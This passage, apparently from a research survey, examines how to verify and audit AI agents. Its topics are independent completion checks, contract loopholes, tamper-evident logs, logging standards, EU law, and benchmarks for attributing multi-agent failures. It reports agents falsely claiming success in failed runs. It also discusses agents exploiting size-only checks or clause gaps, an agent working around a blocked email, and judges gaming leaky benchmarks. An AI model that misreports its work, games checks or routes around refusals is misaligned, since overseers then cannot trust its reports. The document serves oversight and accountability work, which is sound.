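| One look at the site when the agent reports | 1 | 0 |

A single check did almost as well as continuous checking here, except when the task was to delete a file from every site. On that task, a single check missed 9 of the 16 failures, while relying on the agents' own reports missed 12.

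In new runs, a task counted as complete only if the independent program confirmed it. After a failure, the system waited or had the agent try again. Of 112 copying runs, half of them with an artificial 35-second delay, 109 ended with a confirmed copy and three were openly reported as unconfirmed. Later checks contradicted none of the 109 confirmations. The original failures stayed on record, so a copy that arrived after the deadline never counted as on time. For the two models with separate billing, the procedure raised the cost of running the model by 5% to 17%.

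The later checks, like the original ones, compared only the file's size with the expected size, so a file of the right size with the wrong contents would have passed every time. That may be acceptable for an agent that makes honest mistakes, the only kind the study covers, but a dishonest agent could exploit it. In the three-firm order, a program that counts 90 units in the buyer's warehouse could confirm delivery by 1 June without detecting that half of them are broken.

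In a separate comparison, telling the agents exactly what the program would check also reduced failures, from 23 of 56 runs to 8. But the agents still reported success in 6 of those 8 failed runs, so better instructions didn't make their reports reliable.

### When the clauses miss what the parties want

A contract can misstate what its parties want, just as the mistranslated rule misstated R2. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match.

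Their own travel contract has a similar gap. Its goal requires a booking for each of the three nights, but each booking record contains only the hotel, the night and the amount. The agency's agent could book three well-rated hotels in three different countries, obtain the visa and prove that the goal holds. The Airlock would then pay the 300 euros.

Automatic settlement makes such a mistake more expensive. A family that had kept the money could refuse to pay, and a court might well find that the hotels were obviously meant to be near each other. The Airlock can't consider the obvious meaning. Releasing the money without the client's approval protects an honest agency from a client who refuses to pay, but it also lets a dishonest agency get paid by exploiting a loophole. An agent that searches hard for the cheapest way to satisfy the clauses is more likely to find a loophole.

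Ciliberto and colleagues suggest having a language model draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for absurd results they would allow. The family would probably notice the problem before signing if the model showed them the trip with three countries. Reviewed templates for common deals would also help, since many people would have had a chance to find their gaps. Neither idea has been tested for this purpose. If the parties discover a gap only after signing, they have to amend the agreement.

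The problem is much less serious for limits than for goals. "Spend no more than 2,000 euros" and "send the passport only to the consulate" are close to what the family wants, and even a badly planned trip would respect them. "Arrange a good trip" is much harder to put into clauses. The parties can appoint an expert to judge it, as they did for the hotel ratings, but if the expert is a language model, a hotel can word its description to get a better rating. It therefore makes sense to enforce limits automatically, but to release large payments automatically only when the goal depends on facts that someone reliable can sign. For vaguer goals, the parties could use a small escrow or let a person they both accept decide.

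A contract can also express exactly what its parties want and still harm everyone else. Two carriers competing for the buyer's business are also in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by undercutting the other and "cooperation" means keeping prices high. A binding transfer of more than 2 would stabilise their cartel just as it would an honest deal. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that some contracts should need additional approval or disclosure before an Airlock will enforce them, but they leave open who would decide.

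## Keeping a log that can show whether a rule was broken

A payment can go out that shouldn't have, because a rule had a gap or because no monitor enforced it. The parties then need a log from which an auditor can work out what happened. Suppose the three-firm order ran as follows, with a monitor that enforced R1 but not R2:

| Event | What happened |
|---|---|
| e1 | The buyer's agent ordered 90 units from the supplier for 900. |
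| e2 | The buyer's agent accepted carriage at 80. |
| e3 | The carrier's agent asked for a surcharge of 60, and the monitor refused it. |
| e4 | The supplier's agent wrote that the goods had passed inspection, though no signed record existed. |
| e5 | The buyer's agent passed this on to its payment agent as an inspection result. |
| e6 | The payment agent paid the supplier 900. |

The buyer followed R1, because its commitments stopped at 980. It broke R2 at e6 by paying without a record signed by the inspector. An auditor who has only the log may be unable to tell whether a rule was broken.

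### How one missing field hides a violation

Suppose the log entry for e5 reads "inspection result: passed" and doesn't give the source of the result. Two histories fit this entry:

- The inspector signed a record and the buyer's agent passed it on, so the buyer kept R2.
- The buyer's agent passed on the supplier's message, so the buyer broke R2.

The entry for e4 makes the second history more plausible but doesn't rule out the first, since the inspector could also have sent a record. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three verdicts on a rule: kept, broken, or undecidable from the record. Without the third, the auditor would have to clear the buyer by default or accuse it without proof.

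They also prove when the third verdict is unavoidable. A rule is undecidable if a field it requires is missing from every log entry that could supply it, however many other events the log contains. This follows directly from how they define a decidable rule, which is one whose required fields are all supplied by those entries together. The result matters a lot in practice because a field is often missing when the log's format has no place for it, and then the same gap appears in every run. A format that never records where information came from leaves R2 undecidable for every payment based on a reported inspection. It can also leave R3 undecidable, because R3 depends on whether a message drew on untrusted text.

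"Required" has to mean that the auditor can't reach a verdict without the field. If the log lost the price of one commitment but the other commitments already add up to 1,040, the auditor doesn't need the missing price, because the buyer broke R1 whatever it was.

If e5 names its source, the auditor can trace it to e4, a message from the supplier's agent that lacks the inspector's signature. The auditor must still be sure that no signed record existed outside the log. A stricter version of R2 would remove this need by requiring the log entry for every payment for goods to identify the signed inspection record. A payment entry that names no record would then break the rule by itself.

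### Five requirements for a usable log

According to Nian and colleagues, a complete audit finding covers what happened, in what context, whether it broke a rule, who was responsible and how far the evidence can be trusted. Each part places a separate requirement on the log, and a log can meet four of these requirements and still fail the fifth.

| Requirement | What an auditor must be able to do | A gap that would prevent it |
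|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | Reconstruct each relevant action | e2 records an agreement with the carrier but not the price |
| Coverage of the whole run | Find the retries, refusals, approvals and handovers around an action | The log keeps accepted offers only, so e3 is missing |
| Checkable rules | Reach a verdict on each rule | e5 doesn't give the source of the inspection result |
| Traceable responsibility | Follow an action back to the principal | e6 names the payment agent but not the agent that instructed it |
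| Protected evidence | Detect changes to the log | The buyer can edit e5 after the dispute starts |

Counting entries is a poor test of the first requirement. If an auditor needs four fields for each event (who acted, what they did, the amount or text, and the source), a log that keeps only the first two can include all six events but only half of the necessary information. Nian and colleagues therefore measure the share of actions that appear in the log separately from the share of fields it keeps. They also measure coverage of the run's phases separately, because a log that covers nine out of ten phases may have missed one step or a thousand.

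Existing tools rarely record retries and approvals as separate phases, although these can change the meaning of an action. In one example, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent rewrites the message, a person approves the new version, and the email goes out. If the log contains only the last step, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got it right the first time or was working around a refusal.

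A missing approval is ambiguous too, because nobody may have approved the action or the software may have failed to record the approval. Entries that mark the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases, but Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

They call a run auditable if it reaches a chosen threshold on every requirement, but they don't know where the thresholds should be and haven't yet carried out a full audit of any system. An average can also hide a failure on the rule that matters most. A log that can show whether 99 minor rules were broken, but not whether R2 was, would score 99% for checkable rules, even though R2 is the rule the buyer needs checked to get its 900 back.

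### What a scan of agent software can tell us about logs

To find out how far public agent software is from meeting these requirements, Nian and colleagues used an automated scanner to search the source code of six well-known open-source projects, including the programming agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, for security weaknesses. The scan produced 617 findings. It classed 269 of them (44%) as critical and put 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% of all 617 findings concerned tools that accept input from a language model without checking it.

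Nian and colleagues argue that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records, because an attacker who can run commands through an unchecked tool may also be able to alter the log. This is plausible, but the scan didn't examine any logs. A project with a serious weakness could still record every action in full, and a secure one might record nothing. They accept that the findings are only indirect evidence.

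The number 617 is also hard to interpret, because such scanners raise many false alarms. A newer version of the same program produced 680 findings on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and an automatic filter classed 615 of them (90.4%) as likely false positives. Most of these concerned permissions that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The false-positive rate for the six projects may be quite different, but a raw count of findings clearly isn't a count of real flaws.

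None of the eleven earlier benchmarks, tools and frameworks they reviewed met all five requirements. Coverage of the whole run and protection of the evidence were the most neglected. The review covers published research, though, and companies may have better logs that outsiders never see.

### Hash chains, signatures and Merkle trees

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Each entry gets a value calculated from its own contents and the value of the entry before it. A toy version shows the principle: multiply the previous value by 7, add the amount in the new entry, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Starting from 0, the first three events give:

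| Entry | Amount | Original value | Value if someone changes 80 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 900 | 27 | 27 |
| e2 | 80 | 75 | 45 |
| e3 | 60 | 3 | 84 |

The original value for e2 is 75, the remainder when 7 × 27 + 80 = 269 is divided by 97. Changing the price of carriage changes this value and the value for e3, even though nobody edited e3.

The toy version is easy to cheat, because changing 80 to 177 would leave the value at 75. Real logs use hash functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value. They also hash the whole entry, including the time, the sender and the source.

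A chain alone doesn't stop the buyer from changing e2 and recalculating everything after it, so the other firms need a copy of the old value. The buyer can sign the statement "after entry 3, the value is 3" with its private key and send it to the supplier and the carrier, who check the signature with the buyer's public key. If the buyer later produces a log that ends in 84, either firm can prove that the log has changed. The buyer might also keep two logs and show a different one to each firm, but then it has to sign two different values for entry 3. The firms can discover this by comparing the signed statements they received.

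To check one entry in a hash chain, the carrier would normally need the rest of the log, which may contain the supplier's prices. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With H as the hash function, the tree for three entries is:

```
a    = H(e1)     b = H(e2)     c = H(e3)
ab   = H(a, b)
root = H(ab, c)
```

The buyer signs the root. To prove that e2 is in the log, it sends e2, *a* and *c* to the carrier. The carrier hashes e2 to get *b*, combines *b* with *a*, combines the result with *c*, and compares the final result with the signed root. The carrier never receives e1 or e3. In a log of a million entries, such a proof needs about 20 hashes.

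If the entry is predictable, the carrier might still work out e1 by hashing every likely price until one result equals *a*. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this, provided the buyer reveals the number only with the entry.

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, no one can remove or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that outsiders can check. The Aegis firewall described earlier reaches level 3.

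Even level 3 protects the log only after the buyer signs it. If the buyer keeps its log in an ordinary database for a week and signs it on Friday, nobody can rule out changes made between Monday and Thursday. The buyer should sign entries as it creates them and promptly send the signed values to the other firms, because it can still rewrite any entry for which they have no signed value.

The protection also does not ensure that entries are true. If the buyer's agent had written "inspection record signed by the inspector" at e5, the chain would have preserved the false entry unchanged. An event that was never logged leaves no trace in the chain, so an unaltered log can still be badly incomplete.

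### Replaying another firm's program

Messages between firms offer a partial remedy for missing entries, because two parties have a record of each one. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel (2007) built on this in *PeerReview*, a system for finding faulty machines in a network that no single organisation controls. It works as follows:

1. Each machine enters every message it sends or receives in a hash chain. It attaches a signed chain value to each message, and the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement.
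2. Other machines act as its witnesses. They collect the signed values and regularly ask for the log.
3. A witness checks that the log matches the signed values. It then runs its own copy of the program on the recorded inputs and compares the outputs with those in the log.
4. If the outputs differ, the log and the signatures form evidence that anyone can verify by repeating the run. If the machine refuses to hand over its log, the witnesses treat it as suspect until it answers.

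This method can never expose a correct machine as faulty. If a machine's fault affects a correct machine, the faulty machine will eventually be exposed or remain under suspicion, provided that it has at least one honest witness and that messages eventually get through. Haeberlen and colleagues applied the method to a network file system, a peer-to-peer email service and a system for distributing data to many machines.

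In the three-firm order, this would stop the supplier from denying e4. The buyer would hold the message with the supplier's signed chain value attached, and a supplier's log without the message would not match that value. The method doesn't help with a telephone call, or with a message that both sides agree to leave out of their logs.

The replay in step 3 works only if the program is deterministic, so it cannot check a language model's choices. Even if the supplier handed over its model and random seed, small rounding differences could change a word, and the rest of the text may then diverge. A different output on the second run therefore would not prove a fault.

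Perfect replay wouldn't solve the problem either. In PeerReview, the witness's copy of the program defines correct behaviour, so any difference from its output is a fault. If a witness reran the buyer's agent and the agent again described the supplier's message as an inspection result, this would confirm that the model had produced e5, but not that e5 was acceptable.

An auditor can avoid this problem by treating the model's output as a recorded input and replaying only the policy decision. At e3, the recorded inputs are commitments of 980 and a request for 60, and anyone who applies R1 to them gets a refusal. Salfeld-Nebgen says that fully checking a decision based on signed evidence means verifying the signatures, confirming that the evidence belongs to this request, evaluating the policy again and following the hash chain. The log also has to identify the exact version of the policy. If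 the buyer raised its budget to 1,100 the next day, an auditor who used the new limit would find the total of 1,040 within budget and wrongly conclude that the monitor should have accepted the surcharge.

### What current logging standards provide

Many agents reach their tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for the messages between them. Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* says the latest version gives companies central control over which agents may connect to which systems. But the protocol has no built-in standard for tracing or logging what the agents then do.

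That version, dated 28 July 2026, does make it easier to connect records kept in different places, because it standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An auditor can use the identifier to follow a call from the agent's software to the tool server and on to any service the server calls.

The same version removes sessions, which used to link a client's successive calls to a server. Calls about the same order now share only what the sender puts into them, such as a trace identifier or an order number. If the buyer's software includes neither, the buyer may have no reliable way to show that entries e1 to e6 belong together. The project is also phasing out the protocol's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records.

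OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its conventions for AI give common names to things like model calls and agent steps, so different companies' tools can read the same record. The conventions are still at the "Development" stage. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Firms that adopt them now should record which version they used, because the names may change before a dispute arises.

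The defaults suit engineers better than auditors. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, software records an agent's system instructions only if the operator opts in. This protects confidential text, but it may leave an auditor without the instructions the payment agent was following at e6. Many operators also keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. A sample is enough to diagnose a slow service, but an auditor needs a record of every commitment to confirm R1.

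Shared field names don't protect a record from later changes, so firms have to add the hash chain and signatures themselves. They also have to agree on any fields their own rules require, such as the source of an inspection result.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging in AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use.

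The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. activeMind.legal's *Article 19* places the same duty on the companies that provide these systems.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two start dates:

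- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties apply to a system already on the market by the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

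An agent that orders 90 units from another company probably falls outside the high-risk categories, so the three firms can't rely on the act to require a usable log. Even a log that satisfies the act might not show whether R2 was broken. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It lists none for payments or approvals.

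Six months may also be too short. If the supplier's goods carry a one-year warranty, a dispute about the inspection could begin after the logs have been deleted. The firms would do better to set the log fields and the retention period in their contract, with a period long enough to cover the claims they expect.

### How much to record

The simplest way to avoid undecidable rules is to record everything, but then the log itself becomes a risk. Anyone who broke into it would get the buyer's price limits, the supplier's correspondence and perhaps personal details of the inspector and the drivers. Nian and colleagues note that complete records can conflict with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

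Starting from the rules reduces the conflict. The firms can work out which fields each rule requires and leave out the rest:

| Rule | What the log needs | What it can usually leave out |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The amount of each commitment, the limit and the decision | How the agent arrived at a price |
| R2 | The inspection record's identifier, signer and time, and the payment that relied on it | The full inspection report |
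| R3 | The labels on each text or file and the links between events | The texts and files themselves |
| R4 | The three signed confirmations and a hash of the agreed text | The negotiations that led to it |

An auditor can rerun the rules from a log this small, but can't check the facts behind them. If the supplier claims that someone wrongly labelled a file as public, the auditor needs the file. The firms may also write a new rule next year that depends on a field nobody kept.

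As a compromise, each firm can encrypt and store its own full texts and put only their hashes in the shared log. In a dispute, the firm reveals the relevant text to the auditor, who checks it against the hash. A firm can also delete personal data when the law requires it and leave the rest of the chain intact. Nian and colleagues suggest similar measures but haven't established which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

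A hash can't bring back a deleted text, so after deletion no one can decide whether a rule that depends on the text was broken. A firm that has broken a rule could exploit this by deleting the evidence and citing privacy. To discourage this, the contract could set a minimum retention period for each kind of record and provide that a disputed point is decided against a firm that can't produce a text it had agreed to keep. The buyer would then have a reason to keep the source of e5 even if it is evidence against the buyer.

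## Finding the agent and the step at fault in a full trace

Suppose the buyer's log does give the source of e5, so the auditor has the full trace. The supplier's agent claimed an inspection at e4, the buyer's agent passed the claim on as an inspection result at e5, and the payment agent paid 900 at e6. The payment broke R2, but three reasonable ways of asking who was at fault lead to three different agents.

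### What broke the rule, what caused it, and when it was too late

Assume that the payment agent can't see the inspector's records and pays whenever it receives a result marked "passed".

| Question | Step | Agent | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which action broke R2? | e6 | Payment agent | Buyer |
| What is the earliest mistake whose correction would have prevented the breach? | e4 | Supplier's agent | Supplier |
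| When did the breach become unavoidable? | e5 | Buyer's agent | Buyer |

The choice of question therefore decides which firm takes the blame.

An auditor can mechanically identify which action broke a formal rule. The verdict on R2 rests on two facts in the trace: e6 is a payment for goods, and there is no inspector-signed record for those goods. The only action in these facts is e6, so e6 is the violation. With R3, the facts behind a verdict also point to earlier events. The refusal of the email to an unknown address was based on the delivery note and the price file, so an auditor would know to examine both. But those facts show only that the two documents may have influenced the email.

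The mechanical answer can also depend on the order in which agents act. When two sub-agents each accept a surcharge of 15 on top of the 980, R1 flags the second acceptance, although both agents did the same thing.

To find a cause, the auditor has to ask what would have happened otherwise. For e5, a counterfactual test works like this:

1. Keep everything before e5 unchanged.
2. Replace e5 with a correct message, such as "the supplier reports a pass, but there is no signed record".
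3. Run the payment agent again from that point, with a simulated payment tool so that no money moves.
4. Check whether it still pays.

A single rerun proves little because an agent can behave differently each time. If the payment agent paid in 20 of 20 reruns with the original message and in 1 of 20 with the corrected one, the wording of e5 clearly mattered. If the payment agent still paid in 12 of 20 reruns with the corrected message, it would have a fault of its own. The buyer can test e4 in the same way by giving its own agents a different message from the supplier. Finding out why the supplier's agent wrote e4 would require access to the supplier's system.

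In this trace, correcting any of the three steps would have prevented the breach, so the test needs a tie-break. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would turn a failed run into a successful one, and selects the earliest such mistake, which here is e4. This definition assumes that the later steps adapt correctly to the change, which a real rerun doesn't guarantee.

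*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and another has the job of checking it, failure isn't inevitable until the checker misses the error, so the checker is at fault. In this trace, that point is e5, because the buyer's agent could still have asked for a signed record after e4, but after e5 nobody was left who could notice that it was missing. If the payment agent's job had included checking the signature, that point would be e6.

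Some breaches have no faulty step in the trace. If the supplier does nothing and misses the delivery date of 1 June, the violation is a failure to act, and no message caused it. A cause can also lie outside the agents, such as the lack of a monitor to enforce R2. Such a monitor would have refused the payment whatever the agents had written. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an agent is sometimes not at fault, for instance when the program that checks its work crashes or times out.

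### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Changing one step at a time fails as a test when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, no single voter made the difference, yet the votes together clearly caused the win. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by allowing other changes first. An event's degree of responsibility is

1 / (1 + *k*)

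where *k* is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on this event. An event that isn't a cause at all has degree 0.

- In the 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result. So *k* = 5, and each voter has a degree of 1/6.
- In a 6–5 vote, every member of the majority could already change the result. So *k* = 0, and each of the six has a degree of 1.

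The degrees in the 6–5 vote add up to 6, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill. But they remove the effect of timing from R1. Two surcharges of 15 on top of 980 bring the total to 1,010, and refusing either would have kept it within 1,000, so each acceptance has a degree of 1. Three surcharges bring the total to 1,025, and refusing one would still leave 1,010, so each acceptance has a degree of 1/2, whatever the order.

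The formula is less helpful for e4 to e6, because each step was enough to make the difference and gets a 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew before acting, separates them better. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with that rifle has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

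If 98 of every 100 inspection results that reach the payment agent are genuine, its blame for paying is about 0.02. The buyer's agent had the supplier's unsigned message in its input when it wrote e5, so its blame is far higher. Chockler and Halpern add that a court may care more about what someone should have known than about what they knew. A full trace helps establish this because it shows which messages each model received.

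Neither measure accounts for the agent's intentions or what else it could have done, so neither settles a moral question. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refinement that also considers how normal an event was. It would probably rank e5 as the stronger cause, because presenting a supplier's claim as an inspection result is unusual, while the payment agent normally pays on a result marked "passed".

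### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Counterfactual reruns take time, and in a long trace the auditor first needs to know which steps to try. Researchers have therefore tested whether a language model can read a trace and identify the step at fault. In nearly all these tests, "failure" means a wrong answer or an unfinished task, so the scores are only a rough guide to how well a model would explain a broken rule.

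Zhang, Yin and colleagues began this line of work with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions by searching the web and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step at fault by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. In the first round, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Language models were then given the same task. They received the whole log at once, or one step at a time until they reported a mistake, or split in half, repeatedly choosing the half with the mistake until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

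Part of the difficulty lies in the logs, which contain what each agent wrote but not what it had received, much like an entry for e5 without its source. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the Who&When failures can't be attributed reliably from outputs alone. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, tool records and a working copy of each system. They tested a model that could search the trace and knew the correct answer to the task:

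| Evidence available | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and reruns from suspected steps | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The fuller record added about 13 percentage points to the step score, and the reruns added another three. For a firm with a limited budget, this suggests recording inputs properly before building a system for reruns. When the auditor did not know the correct answer, the step score on full traces fell to 26.1%.

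Labelling natural failures by hand is slow, so *Who&When Pro*, the successor to *Who&When*, creates failures on purpose. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, inserts an error at a known step and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs with text, images or video, drawn from 26 existing benchmarks.

### Following information through the trace

An engineer who investigates the payment of 900 wouldn't read the log from top to bottom. They would start at e6, see that it relied on e5, and go back from there. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model do something similar:

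1. A builder reads the log and draws a graph. Each node stands for one or more steps, and each link records what a later node took over from an earlier one and how that went wrong.
2. A critic checks the graph against the log and has errors corrected.
3. A reader starts at a suspicious node and follows the links backward. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms the inherited error.

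On the part of Who&When with automatically assembled teams, the method with Claude Opus 5 found the step at fault in 69 of 125 runs (55.2%), up from 58 (46.4%). The gains came mainly from errors deep in the trace. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy on errors at step 5 or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%. On the harder part of the benchmark, which uses a single team designed by hand, the method found the right step in 29.3% of runs.

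A link in the graph shows where an agent's information came from, but the agent may have misread correct information. In one Who&When run, a calculation correctly gave Braintree and Honolulu as the two presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy, and that went into the final answer. The graph would contain the same link if the calculation had been wrong and the agent had copied it exactly.

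*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks how each decision used its sources. The system first estimates which earlier steps a decision depended on and selects at most two. For each of these, a model classifies the decision as using the source properly, introducing an error, passing on an existing error or repairing one. The final judgement uses these findings but can still place the fault at any step. For the inspection claim, the check should flag e5 for treating an unverified claim as established and classify e6 as passing the error on.

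Across 1,228 failed runs in five groups, BLADE found the step at fault in 57.6% of cases on average, compared with 52.0% when the same model simply read the whole log. In the four groups where Guo and colleagues tested the parts separately, dependency links alone changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +3.5 points. Checking how agents used the information added another 2.4 to 3.4 points in each of these groups. Running the model on all 1,228 traces cost about $1.90, so a firm could afford to run it on every failed order.

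### The best scores so far

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, take a different route. They run the trace through an open model, record its internal activations at each step, and train a small network to recognise the step where the failure began. By October 2026, published results for naming the exact step, without the correct answer to the task, had reached these levels:

| Benchmark | Origin of the failures | Correct step | Method |
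|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Natural | 55.2% | Influence graphs (Bakish and colleagues) |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | Natural | 33.3% | ReCast (Jin and colleagues) |
| TraceElephant, two of its three systems | Natural | 35.7% and 27.0% | ReCast |
| AFTraj | Injected and natural | 84.1% | ReCast, trained on the same benchmark |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | Injected | 91.4% | ReCast, trained on the same benchmark |

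Much of this progress has come from newer general models, without special methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on Who&When with prompting alone. On runs by the hand-designed team, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 named the right step in 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, so 39.3% probably means 11 correct answers.

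The high scores in the last two rows of the table come from a method trained on runs with injected errors and tested on benchmarks of the same kind. The scores may be high because such errors are easy to find, or because the benchmarks contain cues that reveal them.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

A judge that understands a failure should compare steps. In one Who&When Pro run, an agent in a text game announces that a book is ready to be put in place, although an earlier step includes a note that the book wasn't there. The announcement alone isn't enough to identify the error.

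Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, nevertheless built a simple classifier that scores each step from its words alone, without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of this game-playing agent, ALFAgent, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of a second system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole trace, found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs. The words the classifier weighted most heavily included "already", "so" and "now". Injected errors seem to be written in a recognisable way, so a judge can score highly without checking anything.

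A second flaw in ALFAgent also reveals the faulty step. After the injected error, the run resumes without the agent's written reasoning, so the last step with reasoning is the faulty one in 310 of 311 runs. Xu and Gao trained two small models on these labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. When they filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while models without such training lost at most 9. The untrained models were less accurate but more trustworthy, because their answers depended much less on this flaw in the data.

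Guo and colleagues found another leak in Who&When Pro. In 636 of 811 runs from one system, a progress record differed from the log only at the step with the injected error. They removed the record before testing BLADE. Xu and Gao didn't examine ReCast, but smolagents alone supplies more than half of the text runs in Who&When Pro, so a score of 91.4% on that dataset is weak evidence that a method could investigate a real dispute.

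AFTraj shows how the mixture of failures can decide a ranking. The single-step classifier and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of its 163 failures right, but not the same ones:

| Judge | Correct on 108 injected failures | Correct on 55 natural failures | Correct on all 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 71 (66%) | 11 (20%) | 82 (50%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 52 (48%) | 30 (55%) | 82 (50%) |

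The classifier would have come out ahead on a benchmark with more injected failures. Failures in a real order occur naturally, so the middle column matters most to the three firms. However, the two groups also differ in their types of task, which may explain some of the gap.

The scoring method can mislead too. A benchmark called Aegis, unrelated to the firewall of that name, asks for every faulty agent in a conversation. One of its measures, micro-F1, combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of culprits found. If one agent in three is faulty, a judge that blames everybody finds all the culprits and is right in a third of its accusations, which gives

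2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

In Xu and Gao's test, blaming every agent scored 49.2% and GPT-4.1 scored 50.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. When they counted only answers that named exactly the right set of agents, GPT-4.1 scored 20.7% and blaming every agent scored 1.5%. The second measure matters to anyone defending an innocent firm, because an answer that blames an agent not at fault counts as wrong.

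### Always naming the last step

A rule can do well at finding the faulty step without reading the trace. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied customer-service agents that fail without any error message. On its test sets, always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had stopped or handed the customer to a person before finishing, and the benchmark labels that step as the faulty one.

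To see how many failures had a faulty step in the stricter sense, they used replay. They obtained the target state by applying the correct actions to a fresh database, then looked for the agent's earliest change after which those actions could no longer produce the target state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained such a change, and on those the last-step rule did little better than chance. Such changes appeared in nearly 40% of failures on airline tasks but only about 2% on retail tasks, so how often it makes sense to look for a decisive step depends heavily on the kind of task.

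Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best fixed rule, whether that is always naming the first, the middle or the last step. On failures where the agent gave up, the methods they tested do no better than the best fixed rule. Several published methods keep a clear advantage on other benchmarks, so some of the field's progress is real, but a raw percentage can't show how much.

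### When several answers are defensible

The scores so far assume that there is one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They had three experts independently mark every step of 289 logs as faulty or not, give reasons and describe what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst blames the step where the agent starts with code, because they expect agents to search the web first, while another analyst accepts that approach and blames a later step.

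Experts sometimes disagree about which step is at fault because they are answering different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went off course, from the decisive step, where a correction would have saved the run. It doesn't assume that these are the same step. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that a run can also contain several poor steps besides the one a benchmark marks as decisive. Two experts may therefore both have read the trace correctly even if one blames e4 and the other e5.

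In and colleagues rank the steps by how many experts marked them. In the three-firm order, all three experts might mark e5 and only one might mark e4. The firms would learn more from this ranking than from a single name, because they could see which accusation depends on a contestable view of how the agents should have worked.

They also found that models asked several times tend to produce the same range of answers as the experts, with similar reasons. They attribute the poor results on Who&When more to its single labels than to a weakness of the models. This is at least partly convincing, since a judge gets no credit on Who&When for picking a defensible step other than the labelled one. But it is also easier to match any of several answers in several attempts. The finding supports using models to list possible causes, but is weaker evidence on whether to trust their first choice.

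### What a verdict can be used for

Influence graphs identify the right agent in 71.2% of failures on automatically assembled teams. A judge with that accuracy would blame the wrong agent in about 29 of 100 disputes, which is far too many to justify charging a firm 900. Bakish and colleagues themselves warn against treating the output as a definitive assignment of blame.

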